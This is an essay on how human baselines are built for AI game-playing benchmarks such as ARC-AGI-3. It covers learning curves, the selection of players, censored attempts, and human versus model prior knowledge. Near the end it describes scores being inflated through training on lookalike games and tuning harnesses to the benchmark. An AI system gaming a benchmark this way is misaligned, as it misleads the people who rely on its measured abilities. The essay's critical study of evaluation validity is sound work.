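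#### When learners leave the record

The mix of people behind an average can also change. Tutoring software usually moves students on once they have mastered a skill, so those still practicing by the fifteenth exercise are mostly the ones who find it hard. The average then looks flat even if everyone is improving, an effect known as mastery attrition bias. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, cite an analysis of one such program in which the overall curves looked flat, but learning appeared in about 70% of the skills when the researchers separated the students into groups.

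In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, people who can't solve a level never reach the next one, so the strongest players set the baseline for the last levels. If ten people start a game and four finish it, the median for level 1 may come from all ten and the median for level 6 from those four. An AI system therefore faces a stricter human standard late in the game, where levels also count for more. For the same reason, the baselines from level 1 to level 6 don't form a human learning curve.

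### Plateaus, dips and leaps

Individual learning curves are much less smooth than any of these formulas. In *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* (2017), Gray and Lindstedt look for the moments when a person invents a new way of doing a task. A plateau is a stretch without progress. A dip often follows when the person tries a new method and does worse with it, and a leap comes when that method starts to improve their performance. Someone who gives up two-finger typing to learn touch typing goes through all three, and would score lower on a speed test in the first week than before they started practicing.

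Gray and Lindstedt reanalyzed two classic studies of individual performance and found plateaus and dips that led to leaps. They examined a third using changepoint analysis, a statistical method that finds where a series of results shifts to a new level or trend. According to a National Academies description of the lab's work, the researchers also trained people for 31 hours on the video game *Space Fortress* and collected records from tournament players of *Tetris*. The average *Space Fortress* score of nine people rose along an almost perfect textbook curve, but none of the nine had improved that way.

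Dips and plateaus make every stopping point risky. A player whose test ends during a dip gets a lower score for trying a better method, and a rule that ends the test after a few rounds without improvement may end it just before the player's score jumps. Plotting each player's best score so far, as Tsividis and colleagues did for their Atari players, removes dips from the record.

AI agents also seem to improve in sudden leaps. A three-attempt test would have ended before Claude Opus 5 switched to writing programs in *Model Auditor*. No one had the model play twenty rounds of *GemForge*, so we don't know whether the plan it settled on there was its limit or a temporary plateau.

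### Do people differ in how fast they learn?

Crossing curves would be a smaller worry if people's learning rates hardly differed. Koedinger and colleagues (2023) reported exactly this, in a paper whose title calls it "an astonishing regularity." They analyzed 1.3 million exercises that nearly 7,000 students had done in tutoring programs, online courses and educational games. The subjects included mathematics, science and languages, from elementary school to college. Their model is a straight line for each student and skill:

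- log odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts at that skill

The starting level and the learning rate each have a typical value, an adjustment for the student and an adjustment for the skill.

The typical student got 65% right on the first attempt at a skill, and the log odds of a correct answer rose by 0.09 with each further attempt. Students' starting levels varied widely. Students at the 25th percentile of starting level needed about 13 attempts to reach 80% correct, while those at the 75th percentile needed about 4. Students at the 25th and 75th percentiles of learning rate needed about 8 and 7 attempts, respectively.

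Recalculating these figures reproduces most of them. The odds of a right answer are 1.86 to 1 at 65% and 4 to 1 at 80%, a distance of 0.77 in log odds. The quartiles for starting level are 0.83 apart, and dividing each one's distance from 80% by a learning rate of 0.09 gives 13.1 and 3.9 attempts, as reported. The quartiles for learning rate are 0.018 apart, which gives 9.5 and 7.7 attempts. Koedinger and colleagues report a gap of one attempt here instead of nearly two, probably because they took medians over datasets at a different stage. Both gaps are much smaller than the gap of about nine attempts between the quartiles for starting level.

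Learning rates varied about seven times as much across skills as across students, with an interquartile range of 0.132 across skills. If the same holds for puzzle games, the choice of games affects a measured learning rate more than the choice of players.

Other researchers have found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, applied the model to more than 15,000 students studying six mathematics topics in MATHia, a tutoring program made by Carnegie Learning, where all three work. The gap between the upper and lower quartiles of learning rate ranged from under 4% of the average rate in one topic to 26% in another. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports a similar result from more than 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students' starting knowledge varied widely,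 but their learning rate barely depended on their preparation in mathematics.

#### The replies

In the blog post *Critique of Paper*, Skycak objects that the learning rates are less alike than the word "astonishing" suggests. He also points out that the model measures learning only from the start of the practice exercises, after the lesson. A student who learns a lot from the lesson and one who learns little can therefore have the same learning rate, because the model counts the difference as part of their starting levels.

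That objection also applies to AI agents. An agent that works out the rules of a game during its first attempt gets a high first score, and its slope over later attempts is small because little is left to improve. What it learned during the first attempt is counted in its starting level and looks like prior knowledge. A benchmark can avoid this by recording progress within each attempt, or by measuring the starting level from the first few moves.

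Lee and colleagues raise the most damaging problem, which is how much practice the model includes. Students in these datasets made anywhere from a handful of attempts at a skill to several hundred. In one college course, only 16% of the records (each covering one student's attempts at one skill) ran past ten attempts, but those records supplied 80% of the data. Each student's learning rate is therefore the slope of a line fitted to a different amount of practice. Lee and colleagues refitted the model to 20 of the datasets, using only the first ten attempts at each skill.

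The spread in starting level hardly changed, with a median change of −1.5%, but the spread in learning rate grew by a median of 118% and increased in 18 of the 20 datasets. The average learning rate also rose, from 0.088 to 0.126. In nine datasets, short practice records were also compared with long ones. Middle-school geometry students gained 0.284 log odds per attempt in records of up to ten attempts and 0.127 in longer ones.

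A learning curve that flattens with practice would produce this result, because a straight line fitted to the early attempts is steeper than one fitted to all of them. Software that moves quick learners on early would also produce it. Lee and colleagues don't try to decide between these explanations. They also stress that they haven't shown that students learn at very different rates, only that the small spread in rates depends on which attempts the researchers include.

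Typical values give a rough estimate of how much the correction matters. The standard deviation of the learning rate had a median of 0.025 before the cap, and a 118% rise takes it to about 0.055. With an average rate of 0.126, a student at the upper quartile of learning rate would then reach 80% correct in about five attempts, and one at the lower quartile in about nine. Differences in starting level would produce a gap of between six and seven attempts, so starting level would still matter more, but by much less than the original figures suggest.

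Simpson and colleagues had themselves expected a larger spread in the parts of MATHia where every student gets the same number of exercises, and they cautioned that the model was too new for anyone to accept its estimates without reservation. Their replication used the same model on the same type of data, so it doesn't resolve Lee and colleagues' objection.

The finding about starting levels is the most reliable one for a human baseline, because it held up however the researchers analyzed the data. A short test mostly ranks people by what they already knew. It is doubtful that people also learn at similar rates in unfamiliar games, because the students had lessons beforehand and feedback after each answer, which a wordless game doesn't have. Players differed widely in how fast they learned one of Colas and colleagues' games. Even if people all learned at about the same rate, that would be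 no reason to expect a language model to learn at that rate too.

### How long to test

The right amount of practice depends partly on how often someone will do the task. If a company gives an agent a job that comes up once, only the first run matters, so a first-run count is appropriate. If the job comes up a thousand times, the early trials hardly matter. On trial 1,000, Learner 1 takes 25 seconds and Learner 2 takes 9.5.

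Researchers measuring general learning ability have no particular job in mind, so they need to know whether the result changes with more practice. They could let people and AI systems practice a few games for a long time and check who leads at every possible stopping point. Doubling the practice once can miss a later change of leader. Learner 1 leads at trials 10 and 20 but loses the lead at trial 39. Its lead shrinks from 32 seconds to 12 between trials 10 and 20, which is a warning that it may not last. A test is long enough when the leader has stopped changing and the gap has stopped closing, or when both learners have reached a lasting plateau.

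Some of the human data may already exist, because some players in the 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3 replayed games until they had found the shortest solutions. The preview's records may lack some people's first runs, but that matters less for studying later practice, since a missing first run shifts a learning curve by a round or so without changing where it ends. However, the players who chose to keep replaying are probably keener and better than most.

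A new study would cost more than the first-run baseline, but the cost would be manageable. At 7.4 minutes per attempt, ten attempts at one game would nearly fill one of the Foundation's 90-minute sessions, which now cover about nine games. Testing ten people on each of the 135 games would take 1,350 sessions and at least $155,000 in fees. But a sample of games is enough to study how much practice to allow. Testing twenty people on each of five games would take 100 sessions and $11,500 in fees, and later attempts should be shorter than the first. Each attempt would also need a new layout to rule out memorizing.

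Ten attempts may not be enough. If people's curves were still rising or still converging with the models' at that point, the study would have to bring participants back for more sessions. The models' curves may bend for a different reason, because an agent can lose what it learned when the harness compacts its history. On long tests, part of the difference between a person and an agent will come from how well the agent's notes preserve what it learned.

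## Which people should set the baseline

People come to a test after decades of practicing other things, and some have practiced something close to the task. How much earlier practice the human baseline includes therefore depends on who is recruited. Current reference groups range from Atari world record holders to participants in a paid online study, and the same AI system can be far ahead of one group and far behind another.

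### What experts have that novices lack

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner chess positions for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the first try, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the beginner.

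The master's general memory was no better than anyone else's. He recognized familiar groups of pieces and could store each group as one unit, but random positions contain few such groups. Rosenbloom and Newell later used this chunking to explain practice curves. When Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled later experiments in 1996, they found that stronger players do keep a small advantage on random positions, probably because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.

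Memory training shows the same narrowness. In 1980, Ericsson, Chase and Faloon reported on a student who had practiced repeating strings of digits for more than 230 hours. The number of digits he could repeat rose from 7 to 79, but he could still repeat only about six letters.

Psychologists disagree about how much of expertise comes from practice. In 1993, Ericsson and two colleagues argued that most of it comes from deliberate practice, meaning effortful training aimed at particular weaknesses. In their study, the best violin students at a Berlin music academy had practiced alone for about 7,400 hours by age 18, compared with 5,300 for the good students and 3,400 for future music teachers. Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies in 2014 and found that practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music and less than 1% in professions.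 Ericsson replied that many of those studies counted practice that no teacher had designed. When Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated the violin study in 2019, the good students had practiced about as much as the best.

Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli asked Argentine chess players in 2007 about their practice histories. One had reached master level after about 3,000 hours and another after more than 23,000, a nearly eightfold difference. A baseline that fixes the hours of practice but chooses people at random could therefore vary widely depending on who is chosen.

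### Is a frequent gamer a novice?

If expertise applies mainly to the material it was learned on, people who play a lot of video games should have little advantage in a game with new rules. In 2017, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of chess lessons, music lessons and memory training and found almost no benefit to general abilities, especially when the comparison group had also done something engaging.

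The evidence on video games is more divided. In 2018, Benoit Bediou and colleagues found that regular players of action games outscored non-players on cognitive tests by about half a standard deviation, and that people trained on such games in studies improved by about a third of one. That same year, Sala, Gobet and a colleague analyzed the training studies and concluded that training had little or no effect. Regular players may also score higher because people who are good at such tests enjoy such games.

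Gamers know things about games in general, even when a particular game is new to them. The first level usually teaches the controls, a shrinking bar usually limits the number of moves, and a puzzle in a published game has a solution. ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to avoid resemblances to existing games, but theirs still have tutorial levels and rising difficulty, and ls20 gives the player three lives. Someone who has played a hundred puzzle games is new to the rules of ls20 but has a lot of practice at working out rules like them. ARC Prize's list of the ways its participants varied doesn't include gaming experience. In a panel of about ten, two or three keen players could be most of the people who finish a hard game.

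Novices also don't play at random. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,000 people's first encounters with 121 two-player board games. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules, looked at an empty board and estimated how likely each side was to win. The researchers then compared those estimates with several models of how a person might think.

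The best model looks only one move ahead, weighs its own progress against blocking the opponent, and simulates about six quick games with some randomness in the moves. It accounted for 81% of the variation in people's estimates across games, about as much as the noise in the data allows. A model of an expert, which searches about five moves deep and evaluates positions more finely, accounted for 65%, and one that moves at random accounted for 47%. People's estimates were also fairly accurate. In the 78 games where the researchers could calculate the correct result, that result explained 62% of the variation in the estimates.

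These novices therefore had a sensible method that needed very little thought. However, the games were variations on tic-tac-toe and Connect 4, so players knew what kind of game they were looking at, and estimating who will win is different from learning to play. The study is good evidence of how people approach a new game of a familiar kind, but it can't establish how they would approach a game whose goal they had to discover.

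### The groups in use

DeepMind's Atari baseline came from one professional games tester with two hours of practice per game. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call the same scores a "beginner" baseline and argue that using them makes claims of superhuman play misleading. They collected world records for 58 games. On the human-normalized scale, where the tester's score is 100%, the median record was about 4,400%.

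The choice of scale can determine whether a program appears to be above or below human level. Rainbow, one of the strongest Atari programs of its day, had a median score of about 200% on a scale where the tester's score is 100%. On a scale where the record is 100%, its median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games.

Part of that gap could come from playing time, since record holders played for several hours and researchers usually stopped programs after 30 minutes. In games where a good player never dies, the score is roughly proportional to the time allowed. Toromanoff and colleagues tested this by retraining Rainbow under stricter rules and removing the limit. Its median score rose only from 2.61% to 2.83% of the record. The records are a sound measure of how far programs were from the best human play, but not of learning speed, because nobody knows how long the record holders had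 practiced.

At the other extreme, *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents on 170 tasks in 34 browser games, used a baseline from two people, one novice and one expert. According to *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026), both were computer science graduate students and had the same limit as the agents, 100 actions per task. The expert had studied the rules and practiced the controls. The novice reportedly had no prior exposure to the games or tasks, which is hard to believe because the games include Pac-Man, Tetris, Minesweeper and Wordle.

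The novice completed 55.3% of the tasks, the expert 77.1%, and the best agent in the original study 21.2%. Han and colleagues later ran GPT-5.6 Sol in VISTA, a harness that keeps every screen image so the model can look back at earlier ones. The model completed an average of 63.3% over three runs, between the two graduate students' scores. Testing on 170 tasks gives a precise measure of what each student could do, but no information about how much a third person would have differed from them.

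Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, recruited 106 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each person played ten games chosen at random from a set of 100 that the researchers had adapted from popular commercial titles, so each game had about eleven players. Players had a single two-minute session per game. The researchers set the median score of all players, including those who did badly, to 100 on the benchmark's scale.

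Two minutes is very early on a learning curve. The models had much more time to think because the game paused after every second of play while they chose their next moves. They took 12 to 18 times as long as people, and the best of the seven models still averaged only 8.5. Han and colleagues have since reported three runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 120 and 149 on the ten public games. Ying and colleagues describe those games as similar in difficulty to the full set.

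A score of 100 is also higher than an ordinary participant would get. The baseline describes someone who matches the median in every game, which few people do. The benchmark combines games with a geometric mean and counts any score below 1 as 1, so one bad game lowers the overall score a lot. Someone who matched the median in nine games and scored nothing in the tenth would score 63 overall.

The table sets these groups beside the two with the most participants per game.

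| Benchmark | People | Practice before or during the test | Human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, DeepMind | One professional tester | Two hours per game | Average of 20 later games |
| Atari, world records | Record holders in 58 games | Unknown | Highest score on record |
| GameWorld | Two graduate students | None for the novice, unspecified for the expert | Each student's success rate |
| AI GameStore | 106 online recruits | Two minutes per game | Median of all players |
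| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 paid members of the public | One attempt of up to 30 minutes | Median of those who completed the level |
| Learn2Play Bench | 21 to 30 college students per game | Five or ten attempts | Average of the best one, three or five |

The last two human figures depend on who is left after the researchers have discarded part of the group.

### The players who don't finish

ARC Prize has published the human results for ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games. People played them 342 times and solved the whole game 145 times, or 42%. Excluding lp85, which had 54 plays and 15 solves, raises the rate only to 45%. All ten players solved r11l, but only two of 14 solved bp35 and two of 12 solved sp80. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. The rate in the harder private games is probably lower.

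The baseline is a median over only the people who finished, so it leaves out those who didn't, while an AI system scores zero on any level it doesn't finish.

Players tend to fail near the end of a game. In bp35, at least ten of the 14 players completed level 6, but far fewer completed the last three levels, which account for more than half of the game's score. The table is based on the assumption that the Foundation computed the baseline from these published plays.

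| Level of bp35 | Share of the game score | Completed by (of 14) | Baseline comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15.6% | 9 | The fifth-lowest action count |
| 8 | 17.8% | 6 | The fourth-lowest |
| 9 | 20.0% | 2 | The second-lowest |

If all 14 people had continued until they succeeded, the same rule would have set the baseline at the eighth-lowest count on every level. Only two people completed level 9, so its actual baseline is the higher of their two counts.

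The effect on an AI's score depends on how much faster the completers were than the whole group would have been, which nobody has measured. Suppose that in a five-level game the completers' median count is 100%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 70% of what the whole group would have needed on levels 1 to 5. An AI that matches the whole group then gets level scores of 1, 0.90, 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49. These average 77% unweighted and 68% with the Foundation's weights, so an AI that learns as fast as the typical person who started the game would appear well short of the human level.

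The published results also set an upper limit on what an average person could score under the AI's rules. Five of the public games had exactly ten players, so ARC Prize's list of the ten best attempts includes every player. Even if these players had been perfectly efficient on every level they finished, the game cap would have limited their average score to 74% in ar25, 46% in ft09, 44% in ka59, 100% in r11l and 71% in vc33, which averages to 67%. This fits the lower and middle part of momom2's rough estimate of 40% to 80%, and actual scores must be lower because many people were slower than the median.

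Comparisons of total actions have the same weakness. Claude Opus 5.0 in VISTA finished all 25 public games in 7,302 actions, and Han and colleagues report that this is 57.4% fewer than first-time human players needed. The human total of 17,135 is the sum of the baselines for every level. Most of the plays used to set those baselines stopped before the end of the game, so the model's lead over typical players is probably larger than 57.4%.

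### Counting unfinished attempts

Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a trial before anyone knows how long they will survive. Survival analysis is the set of statistical methods for such data. The most common one, the Kaplan-Meier method, comes from a 1958 paper by Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier. It counts a censored attempt among those still going until the player stops.

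Suppose ten people try a level. Four finish, after 20, 30, 45 and 60 actions. Six give up, after 25, 40, 50, 70, 80 and 90. At each count where someone finishes, the method divides the number who finish by the number still playing. The estimated share of players who haven't finished is then:

- share unfinished after t actions = the product of (1 − finishers ÷ players still going) over every count up to t at which someone finished

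| Actions | Still playing just before | Finish now | Chance of finishing now | Estimated share unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 30 | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 79% |
| 45 | 6 | 1 | 16.7% | 66% |
| 60 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 49% |

The estimated share of people who have not finished falls below half at 60 actions, so the median is 60. Under the Foundation's rule, only the four finishers would count, and the baseline would be 45. An AI that took 60 actions would score 100% against a baseline of 60 and 56% against a baseline of 45.

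The earlier calculation for METR's tasks, which divided total hours by the number of successes, assumed that the chance of finishing is the same in every hour. Kaplan-Meier drops that assumption but still assumes that the people who gave up after 25 and 40 actions would have done as well as those who kept playing. That would be reasonable if a time limit had stopped them at random. But in *ARC-AGI-3*, the unsuccessful attempts that ended within 20 minutes lasted a median of 4.7 minutes, so most of these players left by choice, probably because they were stuck.

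In that case the true median is higher than 60. On the most pessimistic assumption, that nobody who gave up would ever have finished, only 40% of the group can do the level and the median doesn't exist. A careful report would give both results, because the truth should lie between them if the people who quit were no better than those who stayed.

Applying the method to one level at a time also leaves out players who never reached that level. In bp35, only six of the 14 players reached level 9, and two of them completed it. Counting actions from the start of the game keeps all 14 in the calculation for every level.

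Botos and colleagues did something similar in their study of people and language models learning colored-square games. They plotted the average level reached against the total number of steps, and kept players who got stuck in the average at the same level until the step budget ran out. They also ran a Kaplan-Meier analysis, but put it in the supplement because they found it less informative about the behavior they wanted to compare. A baseline is meant to show how long a typical person needs, and for that the Kaplan-Meier analysis would be more useful than a median of first wins.

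### Leaving out games and players

The rule that at least two people must have solved a task predates ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports it for that benchmark's evaluation puzzles. The rule is meant to guarantee that people can do every task without training, so an AI's failure can't be blamed on an impossible task. When an ARC-AGI-3 game missed the threshold, staff looked for levels where many players stopped, then watched replays to see what had confused them. A sudden drop in players often meant that the designers had not given them a way to discover one of the game's rules.

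These are good reasons for the filter, but the Foundation removed games that people couldn't solve and kept games that AI couldn't solve. The benchmark can therefore include tasks that people learn and AI doesn't, but it excludes tasks that AI learns and people don't. This follows from Chollet's decision to measure intelligence on a human range of tasks, and the score should be read with that decision in mind.

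The filter also makes people look slightly better than they are, because it uses the same attempts that later set the baseline. If one person in ten can solve a game, a panel of ten will include two or more solvers about 26% of the time, so some very hard games will pass because their panel happened to be good. A fresh panel would probably solve fewer of the selected games than the original players did.

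The Foundation excluded players who hunted for easy games because it thought they had misunderstood the $5 bonus. This reason is less convincing, since sessions had a fixed length and leaving hard games to look for easy ones showed that these players understood the bonus.

Excluding these sessions is still defensible, since someone who isn't trying to learn a game can't show how fast people learn it. The rule that an attempt must have more than 30 actions has the same purpose. But both rules mostly remove failures, and no similar rules apply to models. When a model repeats a poor plan until it reaches the action limit, its score of zero is included. The 42% completion rate would presumably be lower if the discarded attempts were included, although the Foundation hasn't said how many there were in these games.

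### The best of 25 students

Learn2Play Bench goes further and builds its main human results from the most successful players. Li and colleagues had between 21 and 30 college students play each of twenty games. For each game, they selected the one, three or five players with the highest peak scores. Averaged across the games, the peak scores were 84.3 for the best player, 79.1 for the top three and 75.1 for the top five. Because players were selected separately for each game, the "best player" may be a different person in each one.

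All participants averaged 43.6, which the researchers report only in an appendix. Only one AI setup, GPT-5 Mini in the OpenCode harness, falls below that average in their ranking by peak score. The paper's headline finding is that top human players outperform the best agent, but the same data also support the claim that almost every agent outperforms the average student.

Choosing the top scorers in a group guarantees a high figure. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 25 people will on average score 1.97 standard deviations above the mean. The gap between the mean of 43.6 and the top score of 84.3 then implies a standard deviation of about 21 points. On that basis, the top three should average about 76 and the top five about 71, fairly close to the reported 79.1 and 75.1.

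The best player's score therefore depends on how many people the researchers recruit. With five students per game and the same spread, the expected best score would be about 68. With a hundred, it would be about 95, although the normal curve is a poor approximation so close to the maximum of 100. Claude Opus 5.5, with a peak score of 80.1, would beat the best human in the small study and lose clearly in the large one, even though the students in both would be equally good at learning.

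For the AI agents, the researchers averaged the peaks of each agent's three series of attempts instead of taking the highest. In their example, peaks of 40, 60 and 80 count as 60, but they would count as 80 under the rule used for people. The nearest equivalent to the best player of each game would be the best run by any agent on each game, which would be well above 80.1.

Selecting the best players also affects the measured learning speed. A student whose scores rise steeply is more likely to reach a high peak and be chosen, which partly explains why the best players had a learning slope of 7.33, compared with 2.72 for all participants. TasteVal compares models with the best attempt by any expert on each task, which creates a milder form of the same bias because most tasks had only a few experts.

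There is still a case for using top players as the baseline, because they show that a person can learn the game well within the allotted attempts, and their scores are less affected than the average by students who didn't try very hard. Participants received extra pay for the highest scores, so a student who had fallen behind had little reason to continue. The selection rule prefers players with at least two completed attempts when peak scores are tied, which suggests that some records contain only one. The average of 43.6 therefore probably understates what an ordinary student could reach by trying hard in every attempt.

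## What each side brings to the task

Even a student who tries hard on every attempt learned much of what she needs for a new game before she started. She has spent about twenty years looking at objects, picking them up and watching them fall. A language model has no such physical experience, but it was trained on a large part of the internet, including game manuals and walkthroughs. No test can give both the same background. However, researchers can change a game so that one piece of knowledge at a time no longer helps, and measure how much each change slows a player down.

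### One game with its clues hidden

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested people on a browser game they had built. The player climbs ladders between platforms, avoids spikes and a pink monster, and takes a key to a door. The researchers then made new versions, most of which changed only how the game looked. The layout and the shortest route stayed the same.

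Each version had 120 players, recruited on Mechanical Turk, and nobody could play twice. Players were told to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but had to work out the goal themselves. Anyone who succeeded within 30 minutes earned $1.

| Version | Mean time (minutes) | Deaths | Different positions visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
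| Objects drawn as plain colored blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 | About 27,000 |

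In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did, since a player who can't recognize a key has no reason to fetch it first.

So many people quit the version with everything hidden that the researchers raised the pay to $2.25. Many players said they could finish it only by memorizing it. The true average time is probably above 20 minutes, since the slowest players gave up or ran out of time.

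Dubey and colleagues conclude that general knowledge, such as that distinct-looking things are worth exploring and that things that look alike behave alike, matters more than specific knowledge of keys and ladders. I'd put less weight on that ranking than on the overall effect, because the versions build on one another. The decoy version also had plain blocks instead of pictures. Replacing the pictures with blocks raised the time from 1.8 minutes to 4.3, a factor of 2.4, and adding the decoys raised it to 7.7, a further factor of 1.8. The decoys added more minutes (3.4 against 2.5), so the ranking depends on whether the effects are compared as ratios or as added minutes.

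Familiar controls matter too. When the arrow keys worked in reverse, people needed close to three minutes, although nothing on the screen had changed. They needed about as long when the researchers turned the game on its side so that things fell sideways.

#### A learning program on the same kind of game

The main game was too large for any learning program the researchers had, so they compared people with a program on two simpler games. In the first, a robot climbs past fire and a monster to reach a princess. The second has the same structure but unfamiliar textures. Forty people finished the first in just under a minute, with 3,000 inputs, and another forty needed two minutes and 6,500 inputs for the second. That is about 50 inputs a second, so the count evidently includes every instant in which someone held a key down. The program, which had a built-in "curiosity" reward for exploring,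 needed about 4 million inputs for either version.

The program therefore needed about 1,300 times as many inputs as people did with the clues, and 600 times as many without them. If hiding everything slowed people elevenfold here, as it did in the larger game, they would need about 33,000 inputs, and the program would still need 120 times as many. Visual clues explain part of the human lead over a program that starts from nothing, but much of the lead remains without them. The rest may still come from prior knowledge, because the players kept their sense of gravity, their keyboard skills and their expectation that a game has a goal.

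Redrawing a game might also make it visually harder, so the researchers ran the program on redrawn versions of the simple game. Plain blocks, decoys and textured backgrounds made no significant difference to the program, so the missing clues probably explain why people slowed down. The program did need nearly twice as many inputs when every platform looked different. Dubey and colleagues think its type of neural network has a built-in tendency to treat similar patches of an image alike, so even this "blank" learner started with some prior knowledge.

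Knowledge can also slow people down. They took longer with the misleading pictures than with the blocks, which carried no meaning. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed the rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Why blurring Frostbite changed nothing

A year earlier, Tsividis and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite result. Besides measuring learning curves for Atari games, they tested what people need to know before their first game of Frostbite, using a separate group for each condition.

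| Before or during the first game | Players | Mean first score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal play | 71 | 356 | 167 to 545 |
| Blurred birds, fish, crabs and clams | 63 | 417 | 216 to 618 |
| Watched another player's game | 72 | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 |
| Read the original manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 |

Blurring the animals made no significant difference. Reading the manual multiplied the first score by five, and watching an 86-second video multiplied it by three. Without such help, people needed about five minutes of play to reach 1,000 points. The intervals for the manual and the video overlap, so the experiment doesn't show which helps more.

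The two studies can both be right, partly because the blur left the most useful clues in place. Players could still recognize the water, the ice floes and the igloo, which are the things to avoid, stand on and enter. They could no longer identify the animals, but knowing what the animals were would have helped little. Tsividis and colleagues point out that a bird might be food or a threat, and that few people would guess it can push a person along, as it does in Frostbite. In the key-and-door game, by contrast, players could work out the whole plan from the pictures.

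The Frostbite experiment was also too noisy to rule out a fairly large effect. Based on the published intervals, the difference between blurred and normal play is +61 points, with a 95% interval from about −215 to +337. Blurring could have cut players' 356-point score by more than half, and the study might well have missed it. The manual's effect is much too large for noise of this size to explain.

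Both experiments suggest that specific knowledge helps when it includes information about the rules. A manual gives the rules directly, but a picture of a key is informative only if the designer followed convention. A language model that has read about Frostbite may therefore start near the group with the manual, and comparing its first run with those of people who have never heard of the game would make the benefit of that reading look like fast learning.

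### Games built only on core knowledge

The ARC Prize Foundation uses games that nobody can have read about and that need only core knowledge. People have some of this knowledge very early. According to research that Dubey and colleagues cite, infants as young as two months expect an object to move as one connected whole, but they recognize individual objects quickly and accurately only at around 18 to 24 months.

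The ban on letters, numbers and recognizable pictures makes an ARC-AGI-3 game resemble the version with plain blocks. Players see distinct shapes, and shapes that look alike usually behave alike, but players can't tell what a shape is for by looking at it. The designers published only four-character codes for the games, such as ls20, and kept the informal names private because a name could hint at the goal.

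This design removes much of the advantage of having read a lot or grown up in a particular culture. People still benefit from having eyes and hands, which give them core knowledge from the start. Chollet's rule was to compare learners with similar priors. The Foundation lists the priors its games assume, which is half of what he asked for, but a list can't show that a model can use those priors as well as a person can.

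Some conventions also remain despite the ban. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes a routine that uses rules of thumb from game design to guess what each object on the screen is for. Banwait developed the routine on two public games and checked it on the other 23. It identified the player's own piece in 6 of 14 keyboard games and the bar for remaining moves in 10 of 20. That is too unreliable to play by, but trying such guesses first will often save some actions for both keen gamers and models that have read about game design.

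### When a model has practiced on similar games

A new game guards against memorized answers, but a model may have trained on thousands of games of the same type. The Foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received puzzles as grids of digits. The prompt didn't mention the benchmark or any colors, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colors ARC uses for those digits.

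The Foundation also describes how such training could work. A developer asks a model to invent more puzzles in the same style, has it solve them, checks the answers with a program, trains it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, the model has practiced on ones similar to almost any new one. Even without having seen the test, it would be relying on what it learned in training, while the benchmark is meant to measure new learning.

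ARC-AGI-3's rules distinguish two forms of this:

- *Task-specific overfitting* means preparing a system with knowledge of the same games that later test it. To show how easy this is, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. It keeps public-game scores off its official leaderboard.
- *Domain-specific overfitting* means preparing a system for this type of game in general, by training it on lookalikes or by writing strategies for such games into its harness.

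Private games with different mechanics protect well against the first and only partly against the second. The Foundation says it will discount scores that come from targeting the benchmark "to the extent possible," but companies keep their training data private, so outsiders can seldom tell which scores those are. Training on lookalikes could account for some of the rise from under 1% in March 2026 to nearly 100% in September, but not all of it, because OpenAI's two changes to the harness nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score with no new training.

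A competition score can reflect both preparation and learning during the test. Frieder's agent used no weights trained on the test games, but one of the selected submissions switched after six hours to weights produced by reinforcement learning. Frieder's software supports this kind of training on recordings of the agent's earlier runs. Banwait's agent ran a model from the same open family, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on the same type of graphics processor with the same nine-hour limit. It scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, while Frieder's best entry scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Frieder credits a combination of many design and training choices, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from practice.

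People also practice on similar games, as the keen gamers among the Foundation's participants must have done, and this isn't considered overfitting. If that experience is a legitimate part of the human baseline, it is hard to object in principle to a model that has played other games. There is a stronger objection to a model practicing on games made to imitate the test, because no human participant had that kind of practice.

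### Pictures and number grids

When a game begins, a person sees a colored picture and notices at once that one shape stands apart from the rest. A model receives the same screen as 4,096 numbers, one for each cell, and has to work out which of them belong together.

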